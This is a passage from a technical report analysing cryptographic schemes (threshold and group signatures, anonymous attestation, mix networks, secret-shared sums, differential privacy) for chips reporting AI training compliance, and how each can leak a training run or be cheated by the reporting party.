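It is difficult to decide who should hold the tracing key. If the verifier held it, they could read every list as it arrived, and the scheme would protect the run only from third parties. If the prover held it, they could deliberately lose it to avoid a trace. Boneh and Komlo allow for splitting the key among several parties, so the two states could each hold half and agree that refusing to trace counts as a breach. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticizes Boneh and Komlo for leaving the use of the key unrestrained, and its scheme adds witnesses to each trace. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private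 Accountability*, share that concern. They also object to relying on one honest combiner and one honest tracer, so they spread both jobs over several machines.

A stolen tracing key would be worse than a stolen report. Every hourly signature contains its own encrypted list, so a spy who obtained the key could decrypt the verifier's whole archive and reconstruct every run in it. Changing the key every month would limit the exposure to one month's signatures.

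Boneh and Komlo's more compact version would keep the size manageable. At the setting they suggest, it would need about 2,500 curve points of 32 bytes for 100,000 chips, or 80 kilobytes an hour. Tracing one signature would take about 2.6 billion curve operations, and the work of checking a signature also grows with the size of the fleet. Boneh and Komlo had much smaller groups in mind, typically fewer than twenty signers, so the scheme may not run smoothly at this scale.

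They also suggest a more efficient variant in which the key holder can't extract the list of signers but can confirm a proposed list. This might suit an inspection, where the prover would hand over its record of which chips signed and the inspector would check it against the signature.

### What the combiner and the key set-up reveal

In all these schemes, the combiner sees which chips sent a share, so Boneh and Komlo treat it as a trusted party. A verifier that ran the combiner would learn as much as it does from separate reports, so the prover would have to run the combiner.

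The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's combiner much. In Boneh and Komlo's design, even someone who steals the combiner's secret key can't forge a signature or blame chips that didn't sign. A dishonest combiner can leave chips out, but it still needs enough signers to reach the threshold. When several companies share a fleet, however, the one operating the combiner learns about the others' training runs. FROST would spread this information further, because its second round sends the list of signers to every participating chip, so one company's chips would receive an hourly record of which of its rivals' chips were awake.

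The timing of the joint signature can also reveal a run. Suppose each chip sends its share at its own random minute of the hour, and the combiner publishes the signature as soon as the 95,000th share arrives. In an ordinary hour of the invented fleet, that happens after about 57 and a half minutes. If a restart earlier in the hour has kept a sixth of the run's shares from reaching the combiner, it happens about a minute and a half later. Ordinary variation is around ten seconds, even with rack-wide faults, so an observer could log every such restart from the publication times, although the signatures themselves reveal nothing. Publishing at a fixed minute solves this, except in an hour when the fleet misses the threshold and no signature is published.

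Setting up the keys reveals the size of the fleet. To check an aggregate, the verifier needs a public key for each chip, with proof that the chip holds the matching private key. If 16,000 new keys arrive in March, the verifier can guess that a large new cluster is about to open. An agreement that covered chips would probably include an inventory anyway, but it might be yearly and less precise.

A threshold scheme has only one public key, but each chip needs a share of the secret key. If the prover deals the shares, it knows the whole secret and can sign every report itself. If the verifier deals them, it has little to gain by forging passing reports for its rival, but it learns how many chips the prover enrolled and when. The chips can also generate the key together, without a dealer, but in the usual method each chip sends a message to every other, which is about ten billion messages for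 100,000 chips.

A verifier cannot tell from a private threshold signature whether the people who set it up used the agreed threshold. Boneh and Komlo remark that an organisation can disguise its number of signers by creating spare keys. In a compliance scheme, a prover could use spare keys to cheat. If the threshold stays at 95,000 and the prover holds 5,000 spare shares that belong to no chip, it can keep 10,000 real chips out of the count instead of 5,000. The verifier would need to watch the set-up closely or assign it to guarantee processors that it trusts.

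### Racks, halls and sites

A single combiner could handle 100,000 messages an hour, but sending them all to one place is fragile. The signatures could instead be merged in a tree, first by rack, then by hall, then by site. BLS aggregates suit this because adding points gives the same total in any order. Ambrosin and colleagues measured about a third of a millisecond for one addition on a small cloud server. At that speed, merging the signatures would take about 23 milliseconds for a rack of 72 chips and about the same for a hall of 70 racks. In their simulation of a tree of a million low-powered devices, the whole check took 2.5 seconds. The machines in the middle of the tree need no special trust, since a corrupt one can lose signatures but not forge them.

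Threshold signatures are harder to merge because each chip's weight depends on the complete set of signers. The top of the tree has to collect the list of available chips and send it back down before anyone can add the shares.

Whichever signature a scheme uses, its designers have to decide whether to set a tolerance for missing chips in each tier or only across the whole fleet. Boneh and Komlo note that their constructions can require a set number of signers from one group and a set number from another in a single signature. This is attractive to a verifier because it stops a prover from taking all the missing chips from one building, where they would be most useful for training.

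It also makes innocent failures more common. If the invented fleet is divided into 20 halls of 5,000 chips and faults hit whole racks, a hall with a 5% tolerance fails when four of its racks are out at once. Across the 20 halls, that would happen two or three times a day. Raising the tolerance to 9% would cut this to about once a year, but the prover could then hide 9,000 chips across the fleet. The agreement could add a fleet-wide limit of 5,000 missing chips, and the prover would then need at least 12 halls to hide that many.

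Smaller signing groups reveal more about a run. The 16,000 chips fill just over three halls. When a restart stops a sixth of them from signing, each of those three halls loses more than 800 signatures and fails even if 9% are allowed to be missing, whereas the fleet as a whole would have passed with only 5% allowed. If every hall sends its own signature, the verifier sees which three failed together and learns roughly how large the run is and where. A single signature covering all the halls would show only that at least one of them fell short.

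## Anonymous and shuffled reports

Chips can also send separate reports that hide which chip sent each one. Each chip signs in a way that proves it belongs to the enrolled fleet without identifying it, and relays shuffle the reports so that internet addresses and sending times don't reveal the sender. The verifier gets about as many messages as before, but can't connect any of them to a particular chip.

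### Signing as an unnamed member

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. A group manager gives each member its own private key, and anyone can check a member's signature with the group's single public key, but the check doesn't show which member signed. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a diabetes study in which a hospital accepts readings only from genuine glucometers. If each glucometer signed under its own public key, the hospital could link all of a patient's readings. A group signature shows the hospital only that a genuine device took the reading.

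The manager can undo this anonymity. *CACTI* (2020), a paper on replacing CAPTCHAs, lists an "open" operation that lets the manager identify who made a signature. In a compliance scheme, a verifier acting as manager could identify the chip behind every report, and a prover in that role could enrol chips that don't exist.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is a kind of group signature that nobody can open. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Scrappy*, describe how a device joins and signs:

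1. The device creates a key pair and sends the public key to an issuer, along with a certificate from the device's manufacturer.
2. The issuer checks the certificate and refuses any device that it has already enrolled.
3. The issuer makes a credential for the device's public key and encrypts it so that only that device can read it.
4. To sign a report, the device proves in zero knowledge that it holds a private key with a valid credential.

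A chip's proof that it holds a credential looks different every time, and even the issuer can't tell which credential the chip used. The verifier can therefore issue the credentials itself. This suits two states that distrust each other, because the prover can't enrol invented chips and the verifier can't trace a report to a particular chip.

A report can still show which issuer enrolled the chip. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017), which tests security protocols with an automated tool, found that an eavesdropper on DAA can learn this. If every site had its own issuer, each report would reveal the chip's site. A dishonest verifier could create the same leak by using a different issuer key for each building, so the prover should check that all its chips have credentials under one key.

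### What became of the deployments

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, developed DAA for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most PCs. Manufacturers have built DAA into millions of chips. The current standard, TPM 2.0, uses a faster version based on elliptic curves, but Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found serious faults in it in *One TPM to Bind Them All*. The published security proofs were wrong, and software on the computer could use the TPM's commands to learn a lot about its private key. On one common type of 256-bit curve, this could reduce the key's strength from 128 bits to 85, making it about nine trillion times easier to find. The faults also let someone who later took over a computer identify its past anonymous signatures.

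An earlier repair had let a tampered TPM hide information in a number that was supposed to be random. A guarantee processor could use the same trick to put a serial number in every "anonymous" report, which would worry a state whose chips report to a rival. Camenisch and colleagues designed TPM commands that provably prevent such leaks, and the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes by the time the paper appeared.

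Intel developed its own version, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), and said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. Intel used EPID to attest programs running in SGX, a protected part of its processors. It shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. By then its newer server processors no longer supported EPID. Intel said data-centre customers had moved to ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Those customers were probably checking machines they owned or rented, so they had little reason to hide which machine had signed. A company whose chips reported to a foreign government might prefer anonymous signatures.

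Other attempts to spread DAA have been less successful. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, wrote a version for security keys called ECDAA. In April 2020, de Water reported that the source code of Chromium and Firefox had no support for it (*Remove ECDAA?*, 2020). A month later, Langley deleted it from the draft of WebAuthn, the web's login standard (*Remove mentions of ECDAA*, 2020). *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026), a draft that would have fitted DAA into the internet's general framework for attestation, expired in September 2026.

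The hardware can handle DAA. Akama and colleagues ran it on an ordinary TPM, and the whole exchange took 0.32 seconds and 679 bytes. At that size, if the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips reported hourly, it would generate about 68 megabytes of traffic an hour.

### Shuffling removes names and keeps the count

A mix network, which Chaum proposed in 1981, hides the address a report came from and the moment it left, which an anonymous signature doesn't. The sender pads each message to a standard length and encrypts it in layers, one for each relay on the route. Each relay collects a batch of messages, removes the outer layer from each one, and forwards the batch in a random order. Removing a layer changes how the whole message looks, so someone watching both sides of a relay can't match the messages going in with those coming out.

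According to *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022), one trustworthy relay on the route is enough to keep reports anonymous. A prover that owns the whole fleet can therefore run a single relay itself. As with the combiner of a joint signature, the verifier doesn't have to trust that relay much, because the relay can drop reports but not forge them. If several companies share the fleet, each can run one relay and trust its own.

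Shuffling changes the order of the reports but not their contents. If a report can take one of *k* forms, the verifier still learns *k* counts every hour, one for each form. Suppose each report has a flag that shows whether the chip has started a new session since its last report. In an ordinary hour, about 1,000 reports have the flag set. In the hour when the invented 16,000-chip run starts, 16,840 do. The verifier no longer knows which chips sent them, but it can still subtract the background and estimate the size of the run just as accurately.

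A more careful design would leave out the flag and send only passes. Each ten-minute restart would still lower the number of passes by about 2,600, as with a joint signature that reveals how many chips signed. Without names, the observer couldn't work out the size of the run by comparing the lists of missing chips from two restarts. It would have to guess how long restarts last and scale up the drop. If a second run used 10,000 chips, its restarts would cause drops of about 1,700, so the observer could still tell there were two runs, but two runs of the same size would look like one run that failed twice as often.

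The relay could also hold the reports for a day and release them together. At the rate Meta's Llama 3 run stopped, the invented run would stop eight or nine times a day. Missing reports would rise from about 24,000 to about 47,000 a day, so the verifier would still notice the run but could date its start only to the day.

Better mixing can't remove the count, and the anonymity it can provide is also limited. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymity Trilemma*, showed that against an observer who watches the whole network, a protocol can have at most two of strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic. In a follow-up, *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020) found that users who coordinate can do better than the first result predicted, though according to the subtitle, coordination "is not enough". These results set upper limits on anonymity,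 while *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026) proves a lower limit for a basic design in which many relays share the traffic.

Compliance reporting can tolerate the trilemma because its messages can be delayed. A verifier that gets hourly reports loses little by waiting another hour, and 68 megabytes is so little traffic that doubling it with dummy messages would add almost no burden. But anonymity in these results means that messages can't be matched with their senders, so the verifier could still count the reports even with a perfect mix.

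Shuffling hides the site of a run only if several sites send their reports through the same shuffling relay. Suppose the fleet is spread over five sites of 20,000 chips each. If each site has its own relay, the verifier can locate the run by seeing which relay's numbers changed. If all five sites share one relay, the run could be at any of them. Anyone tapping the lines into the relay could still see one site's traffic fall during a restart, so each site would have to replace its missing reports with dummy reports, which the relay would discard.

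Companies such as Nym, HOPR and Elixxir were running mix networks in 2021. *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (2021) simulated how delay, traffic volume and dummy messages affect the anonymity these networks provide. Penrose, described in the next section, also sends GPU data over an anonymity network. Hiding reports among other customers' messages could confuse an eavesdropper, but the verifier receives only the reports and can still count them.

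Location checks would undo part of the protection that anonymous, shuffled reports provide. A chip that proves where it is by answering a timed signal can't send its answer through a relay that adds delay. A direct anonymous attestation (DAA) signature could hide which chip answered, but the verifier could still count the answers from each region.

### Intersection attacks

Even when several sites share a relay, an observer can learn more by comparing reports from many hours. Suppose the reports include a workload class, and one of the five sites loses its network connection for an hour. If the number of "training" reports falls by 16,000 in that hour, the run is almost certainly at that site. This is an intersection attack, in which the observer records who was present or absent at each event and looks for the overlap.

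The best-known mathematical treatment concerns people sending messages. Danezis's *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* considers a mix that handles *b* messages per round, each from a different sender. One sender, Alice, takes part in every round the attacker studies and always writes to one of her *m* regular correspondents. The other senders each choose a recipient at random from all *N* possible recipients. In any single round, the attacker knows only that Alice's message went to one of the *b* recipients.

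An earlier method looked for rounds with no recipients in common, and the work grew exponentially with the number of messages. Danezis simply averages the rounds. Over time, the share of messages that each person receives approaches

*O* = (*v* + (*b* − 1)*u*) / *b*

where *v* describes how Alice's messages are spread over the recipients and *u* describes the same for everyone else. An attacker who knows *u* can subtract it and recover *v*. The attack works if *m* < *N* / (*b* − 1), and the number of rounds it needs is about

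[*ml*(√(*m* − 1) / *m* + √((*N* − 1)(*b* − 1)) / *N*)]²

where *l* is 2 for 95% confidence and 3 for 99%. With 1,000 possible recipients, 50 messages per round and ten correspondents, the attacker needs 109 rounds for 95% confidence and 245 for 99%. The paper doesn't test the attack on real traffic, and its model treats all the other senders as alike.

Danezis expects the attack to carry over easily to other anonymity systems. For chip reports, the observer would compare the totals from hours when a site was reporting with those from hours when it wasn't. A 90-day run provides 2,160 hourly totals. The attack requires telling these hours apart, which an eavesdropper on the site's line couldn't do if the site sent the same number of messages every hour, using dummy messages for silent chips.

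Lasting pseudonyms make the attack much easier. Suppose each chip signs anonymously but attaches the same random-looking label to its reports for months. When a site loses its connection, 20,000 labels disappear for an hour, and from then on the observer knows which labels belong to that site. The observer can also identify which labels disappear together whenever the run restarts, as it could with ordinary keys. Together, these observations reveal which labels belong to the run and where its chips are.

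### One chip signing for many

A scheme without labels would be easy to cheat. A prover that extracted the private key from one enrolled chip could sign 100,000 passes an hour with it while every chip in the fleet did forbidden work, and the verifier could not tell that the passes all came from one key.

The remedy is a label that lasts for only one reporting period. In DAA, a signature can include a tag

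*T* = *x* · *H*(basename)

where *x* is the chip's private key, *H* turns text into a point on the curve, as in BLS signatures, and the basename is a text that everyone uses. The chip also proves that it used the same *x* for the tag as for its credential. If the basename is the date and hour, a chip that signs twice in an hour produces the same tag twice, and the verifier rejects the second report. The next hour's tag looks unrelated to anyone who doesn't know *x*.

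Akama and colleagues use such tags to limit how often a device can use a website. An older scheme, from *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006), lets a user authenticate anonymously up to *n* times per period. Hourly compliance reporting would need only *n* = 1.

The verifier counts the different tags and compares the count with the number of enrolled chips. With 100,000 chips enrolled and a tolerance of 5,000, at least 95,000 different tags must arrive every hour. A stolen key now gives the prover only one tag an hour, so to free 4,000 chips beyond the tolerance it would have to extract 4,000 keys.

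The lifetime of the tag determines how much the verifier can check and how much an observer can learn:

| Tag changes | What the verifier can check | What an observer can learn about a run |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | Passes are valid, but could all come from one chip | The count of reports |
| Every hour | Each chip passes once an hour | The count of reports |
| Every day | Also how many chips are missing all day | Its size, by comparing restarts within a day |
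| Never | Also which labels go missing for months | Its members, and their site after an outage |

With hourly tags, as with threshold signatures, the verifier can't tell whether the same chips are missing every hour. A separate weekly report with its own tag would reveal how many chips were missing all week, though not which ones.

The verifier must not choose the basename freely, because using the same one for months would turn the tags into lasting pseudonyms, and sending a different one to each building would reveal the site. The guarantee processors should therefore accept only basenames that the agreement fixes in advance. They would also need accurate clocks, because small clock errors can compromise privacy, as Akama and colleagues warn. For example, a chip whose clock ran fast would switch to the next hour's tag too early. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) avoids these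 problems by leaving out the basename, but a verifier using that version couldn't detect double signing.

Tags also make the later theft of a chip's private key more damaging. Anyone who obtains the key can compute the chip's tag for every past hour and look for those tags in the verifier's archive. Doing this for 16,000 chips over 90 days takes about 35 million tags, which is little work for a computer. Chips could limit the damage by enrolling again with new keys every month and erasing the old ones.

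Counting tags can reveal a missing report only if the chip was enrolled, so the count becomes less useful as more chips are left out of the enrolled total. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking who owns them and where they are, but they expect chips already in use to be a challenge. Scher and Thiergart say that finding those chips would depend on self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which they consider less reliable than fitting new chips at the factory.

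The verifier can learn the fleet's size and growth from the total, just as it can from the public keys for an aggregate signature. Enrolling chips in quarterly batches would obscure when each chip was added, but new chips would have to stay idle or go unmonitored until the next batch. The verifier can also see from the total how many chips are missing each hour, which reveals the run's restarts. To avoid this, someone else would have to count the tags and tell the verifier only whether there were at least 95,000.

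## Secret totals and added noise

A verifier can count how many chips are training without seeing each chip's report. Suppose every chip in the fleet sends a 1 each hour if it is training and a 0 if it isn't. Cryptographic methods let servers add up these numbers without being able to read them, so the verifier receives only the total.

### Adding up numbers in pieces

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system for collecting statistics from many devices. In its simplest version, each device splits its number into random pieces and gives one piece to each server, which is called additive secret sharing. The servers add modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing each sum by that prime. The prime must be larger than the number of devices.

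Here is the sum for three chips and two servers, with 97 as the prime. Chips A and C are training and chip B is idle.

| Chip | Value | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 63 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 86 |
| Total modulo 97 | 2 | 30 | 69 |

Chip A picks 35 at random as its first piece. Its second must be 63, because 35 + 63 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Server 1's pieces add up to 127, which leaves 30, and server 2's add up to 166, which leaves 69. The servers publish these remainders, which add up to 99. Dividing that by 97 leaves 2, the number of chips that are training. Each piece that a server receives is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, so the server can't infer anything about a chip from the piece it sent.

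A faulty or rigged chip could ruin the total by sending pieces of 5,000 instead of 0 or 1. Prio therefore makes each device send the servers pieces of a proof that its number is in the allowed range, which the servers check by exchanging a few hundred bytes. In a test with five servers around the world, this made collection 5.7 times slower than gathering the numbers openly, while an older type of proof made it 267 times slower. Neither proof shows that the number is true, so a chip that is training could still send a 0. The scheme would need a guarantee processor to supply the number.

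The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has been working on a standard for this kind of collection. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is the latest draft, from October. It uses exactly two servers. Each device encrypts one piece of its report for each server, and a third party, the collector, receives and combines the servers' totals. The arithmetic comes from a companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026).

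The collector also learns how many reports went into the total and what period they cover. For a fleet of chips, this would reveal restarts, just as a count of shuffled reports does. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that devices report at regular intervals regardless of what they have measured, but a chip without power can't report.

### Who runs the servers

Prio keeps each device's number secret as long as one server is honest. Two rival states could therefore run one server each, and the prover could rely on its own to protect its numbers. But Prio guarantees a correct total only if every server is honest. A prover hiding 4,000 chips could subtract 4,000 from its server's result before publishing it, and the verifier could not detect the change.

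Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh explain that protecting the total from cheating servers weakens secrecy. If the total has to stay correct when *k* of the *s* servers cheat, the scheme can keep the numbers secret from at most *s* − *k* − 1 servers working together. With two servers, one of which might cheat, either server could read everything. With three, the numbers could be kept secret from any single server, which would be enough if neither state could win over the third operator. Petrie and colleagues doubted that the major powers could agree on a neutral inspector, but the third operator would need less trust than an inspector because it would see only random-looking numbers. The alternative is to keep two servers and run them on hardware that both sides have audited.

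### Adding up encrypted numbers

The second approach uses encryption that allows addition. In the Paillier scheme, anyone can encrypt a number *a* with a public key (*g*, *n*) by choosing a random number *r* and computing *g*^*a* · *r*^*n* modulo *n*². Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives

(*g*^*a* · *r*^*n*) · (*g*^*b* · *s*^*n*) = *g*^(*a*+*b*) · (*rs*)^*n*

which is an encryption of *a* + *b*. A server without the private key can therefore add up 100,000 encrypted numbers, and the holder of the private key decrypts the total.

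McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, use this method to profile GPUs. Their purpose is to help chip designers see how customers' programs use the hardware, without showing the designers what any customer runs. Penrose works as follows:

1. Each GPU takes a reading once in every 10,000 kernels, the small programs that make up a GPU's work.
2. After 10,000 readings, it sorts them into a histogram with 128 bars and encrypts each bar with the designer's public key.
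3. It sends the histogram to an aggregation server through Tor, an anonymity network, along with a scrambled label for the application.
4. The server adds up the encrypted histograms for each label, and once a day the designer receives the totals and decrypts them.

McDougall and colleagues simulated Penrose on 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 applications at 10% load. It collected readings from over 99% of the applications' kernels, on average, in 8 to 24 hours. On real A100s, it slowed programs by 0.045% on average, but by up to 7% for some short ones. They also ran it on 32 GPUs for 470 hours in all, and the measured collection times matched the simulator's predictions. One server could add 8,075 histograms a second and needed to handle only 33, at a cost of about 6 cents per GPU per year. An hourly compliance total for 100,000 chips would need about 28 additions a second, each of a single number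 instead of a histogram.

In a compliance scheme, the verifier would hold the private key and the prover would run the aggregation server. Penrose assumes that the two parties don't collude, which is more plausible for rival states than for two companies in one industry. Even without collusion, the prover's server could lower the total by adding an encrypted −4,000, because anyone can encrypt with the public key. The machine that combines joint signatures can't be used to cheat in this way, because it can't forge a chip's signature.

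Penrose doesn't test whether encrypted totals hide a training run. McDougall and colleagues profile each GPU separately and leave correlations between GPUs to future work. The aggregation server would probably notice a large run from the labels. The chips in a synchronous run execute nearly the same kernels, so their histograms should arrive under the same label. At Penrose's usual rate of one histogram per GPU every 50 minutes, a 16,000-chip run would send about five a second. The server couldn't tell which program the label stood for, but it could see when the label first appeared and how many histograms arrived under it.

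McDougall and colleagues also considered adding random noise to the data, but rejected it because in their experiments it made the fine detail of the histograms useless. That objection may not apply to compliance reports, where the verifier wants one number rather than 128.

### What a correct total gives away

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh state that an attacker on Prio learns nothing about the honest devices' numbers except what the total itself reveals. But the total can reveal a lot about a large training run. Suppose 12,000 of the invented fleet's chips are already training, 10,000 on one run and 2,000 on small jobs. When the 16,000-chip run starts, the hourly total rises from 12,000 to 28,000. The verifier can find the run's starting hour and size with one subtraction, which is easier than using separate reports, where it would first have to remove the background rate. It doesn't learn which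 chips are involved, or where they are if the total covers several sites.

The draft standard's safeguards don't prevent this. The standard requires a minimum number of reports for each total, but a total over 100,000 chips meets any reasonable minimum even though 16,000 of the reports describe a single job. Geoghegan and colleagues also forbid the servers to add late reports to a published total and publish it again, because the difference would expose the late reports. The verifier in the example compares totals from two different hours, which the rule allows.

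### How statistical offices decide what to publish

National statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish totals for companies. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on confidentiality in statistics, gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The region's total is a good estimate of that company's turnover, and its competitors will know which company it is.

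A national total can have the same effect. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, a guide for Ireland's statistics office, gives an invented example in which the country's 100 mining companies have total sales of €105 million. Two secretive uranium companies account for €100 million of that, and one of them has 95% of the uranium sales. Anyone who knows that uranium dominates Irish mining can estimate uranium sales from the national total, and each of the two companies can estimate the other's sales.

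Offices test a total before they publish it. The table applies the common rules to the total number of chips in training, counting each run or job as one contributor. The largest run uses 16,000 chips, the second largest uses 10,000, and the small jobs together use either 1,000 or 2,000.

| Rule | The office withholds the total if | Small jobs use 1,000 chips | Small jobs use 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
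| Minimum frequency | There are fewer than 3 contributors | Publish | Publish |
| Dominance of one | The largest exceeds 90% of the total | Publish | Publish |
| Dominance of two | The two largest exceed 90.9% of the total | Withhold | Withhold |
| *p*%, with *p* = 10 | The rest add up to less than 10% of the largest | Withhold | Publish |

The last two rules allow for a reader who is also a contributor. The owner of the 10,000-chip run can subtract its own chips from the total to get an upper limit on the largest run. If the small jobs use 1,000 chips, the limit is 17,000, only 6% too high. If they use 2,000, it is 18,000, or 12.5% too high, which is vague enough under the *p*% rule. sdcTools favors the *p*% rule because it measures the error against the contribution that needs protecting. The dominance-of-two rule measures the error against the total, so it withholds some figures unnecessarily.

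None of these rules would hide the run for long, because they test each total on its own. Suppose 50,000 chips were already training on many different jobs. The new total of 66,000 would pass every test in the table, but subtracting the previous hour's total would still reveal a run of 16,000 chips. Withholding totals can also reveal a run. If the total is published every month until a large run begins and is then withheld, readers learn nearly as much from its absence as they would have from the number.

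sdcTools also warns that offices must keep the parameters of the last three rules secret, since a reader who knew them could narrow down the withheld figures. Two states that negotiated a scheme would both know the parameters. And a verifier can't check compliance with a figure that it doesn't receive.

### Noise that hides one chip

The servers could instead add a random number to each total before publishing it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh recommend this as a defense against attackers who compare totals. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a simple method in which each server adds its own noise, so that one dishonest server can't remove all the noise.

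Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures how much such noise hides. Let *M* be the noisy procedure that produces the published number. *M* has privacy parameter *ε* if, for any two collections of reports *D* and *D*′ that differ in one chip's report, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

If *ε* is small, every result is almost as likely with the chip's true report as with a different one. At *ε* = 1, changing the report can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. A reader who initially thought the chip was equally likely to be training or idle could end up at most 73% sure which it was doing.

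The usual way to meet the definition for a count is to add Laplace noise, which is most likely to be near zero and becomes less likely by a factor of *e* for every *b* chips away from zero. One chip changes the true total by at most 1, so it shifts the distribution of results by at most one chip and changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*). Setting *b* = 1/*ε* therefore gives the required guarantee. The standard deviation is √2 · *b*, so at *ε* = 1 the noise is typically one or two chips.

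That noise does not hide a run of 16,000 chips. Changing one chip's report can multiply the probability of a result by up to *e*^*ε*, so by the group privacy property, changing 16,000 reports can multiply it by up to *e*^(16,000*ε*). At *ε* = 1, that factor has nearly 7,000 digits, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on what the result can reveal about the run.

Noise added by the chips themselves has the same weakness. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh discuss randomised response, in which each device sometimes sends the opposite of its true answer. In their example, a million phones do this 49% of the time to hide whether they have a particular app. If 1% of the phones have it, the company collecting the answers will wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do. But if 16,000 of 100,000 chips start training, and each chip flips its answer 49% of the time, the hourly number of 1s rises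 by about 320, which is about twice its standard deviation of 158. Over a day of hourly reports, the evidence would reach about ten standard deviations, although nobody could say with any confidence whether a particular chip was training in a particular hour.

To hide the whole run at a privacy parameter of 1, the servers have to treat its 16,000 chips as one contributor. This makes *b* = 16,000 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 22,600 chips. If each of two servers adds that much noise so that the protection doesn't depend on the other, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 32,000 chips, almost a third of the fleet.

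### Why the noise blinds the verifier too

A reader who wants to detect the run from one noisy total has to decide which totals count as evidence of it. Call this set *S*. The false alarm rate is the probability that the total falls in *S* when there is no run, and the detection rate is the probability that it does when there is one. The privacy guarantee limits how far apart the two can be:

detection rate ≤ *e*^*ε* × false alarm rate

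If the noise hides the run at *ε* = 1, a reader who accepts 5% false alarms therefore detects it at most 2.72 × 5% = 13.6% of the time. With Laplace noise, a reader who knows exactly how many other chips are training can reach this limit by raising the alarm whenever the total is at least 36,800 chips above its usual level. A reader who is unsure of that number does no better.

The proof holds for every possible *S* and makes no assumptions about the reader. A cleverer test or a faster computer therefore doesn't help, whether the reader is a spy looking for a military programme or a verifier looking for a breach. If the verifier gets only the noisy total, noise that hides a lawful run from spies hides that run, and any unlawful run of the same size, equally well from the verifier.

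Smaller runs are even harder to detect. About 3,200 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The table shows the highest possible detection rates when Laplace noise is added to a single total and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Standard deviation of the noise | *ε* for the 16,000-chip run | Detection of the 16,000-chip run | Detection of a 3,200-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|
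| 22,600 chips | 1 | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| 11,300 | 2 | 37% | 7.5% |
| 4,500 | 5 | 97% | 13.6% |

The bottom row shows a case where noise could be useful. If an agreement banned only very large runs, noise of 4,500 chips would reveal most runs of 16,000 chips while largely hiding those of 3,200. The parties would have to agree that size alone makes a run unlawful, and that the runs to be kept secret are much smaller than those to be detected. The invented fleet is the opposite case, because the lawful run to be protected uses 16,000 chips and the possible breach uses 3,200.

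A false alarm rate of 5% is also generous, since it would mean about 108 false alarms in 90 days of hourly totals. A verifier who could tolerate only one false alarm a year would detect the 16,000-chip run from a single total at most 0.03% of the time under the noise in the top row.

### Averaging many totals

The limit applies to a single total, but a run that lasts 90 days affects 2,160 hourly totals. If the servers draw fresh noise every hour, anyone who reads the totals can average it out. After a day, the noise in the average has fallen from 22,600 chips to about 4,600, and a run of 16,000 chips stands out by three and a half standard deviations. After 90 days, the noise is under 500 chips, and both the verifier and any spy who reads the same totals can easily detect the run.

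Using the same noise every hour is worse, because the reader can subtract one hour's total from the next to cancel the noise and find the exact size of the jump.

To make the guarantee cover the whole 90 days, the servers have to add much more noise to each total. The privacy parameters of separate releases add up, so with Laplace noise each of the 2,160 hourly totals could have only 1/2,160 of the allowance, and its noise would have a standard deviation of about 49 million chips in a fleet of 100,000. Bell-curve noise can be smaller over many releases. If its standard deviation were about 740,000 chips on every total, a reader who averaged all 2,160 totals and accepted 5% false alarms would detect the run 26% of the time. That standard deviation is still more than seven times the size of the fleet.

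Publishing one total for the whole quarter avoids the repetition, but both readers would still be limited to 13.6%, because the run would contribute 34.6 million chip-hours to that total and the noise would have to be scaled to match.

### A separate channel for the verifier

Publishing a noisy total and sending the exact one privately to the verifier would protect the run from third countries and competitors, but no better than encrypting the total for the verifier and publishing nothing. Neither method would address the prover's original concern, that the verifier itself is the observer.

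The limit applies to everything the verifier receives, across all channels combined. If the verifier can detect a run of 16,000 chips more than 13.6% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the messages don't hide the run at *ε* = 1.

Surprise checks are a more promising kind of separate channel, since the verifier would see exact figures only on a few randomly chosen days. Short jobs could stay hidden by falling between checks. But any check during a 90-day run would reveal the run and its size. The verifier would know the start date less precisely, and would have to wait for the next check to learn whether the run had ended.

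### Totals of something else

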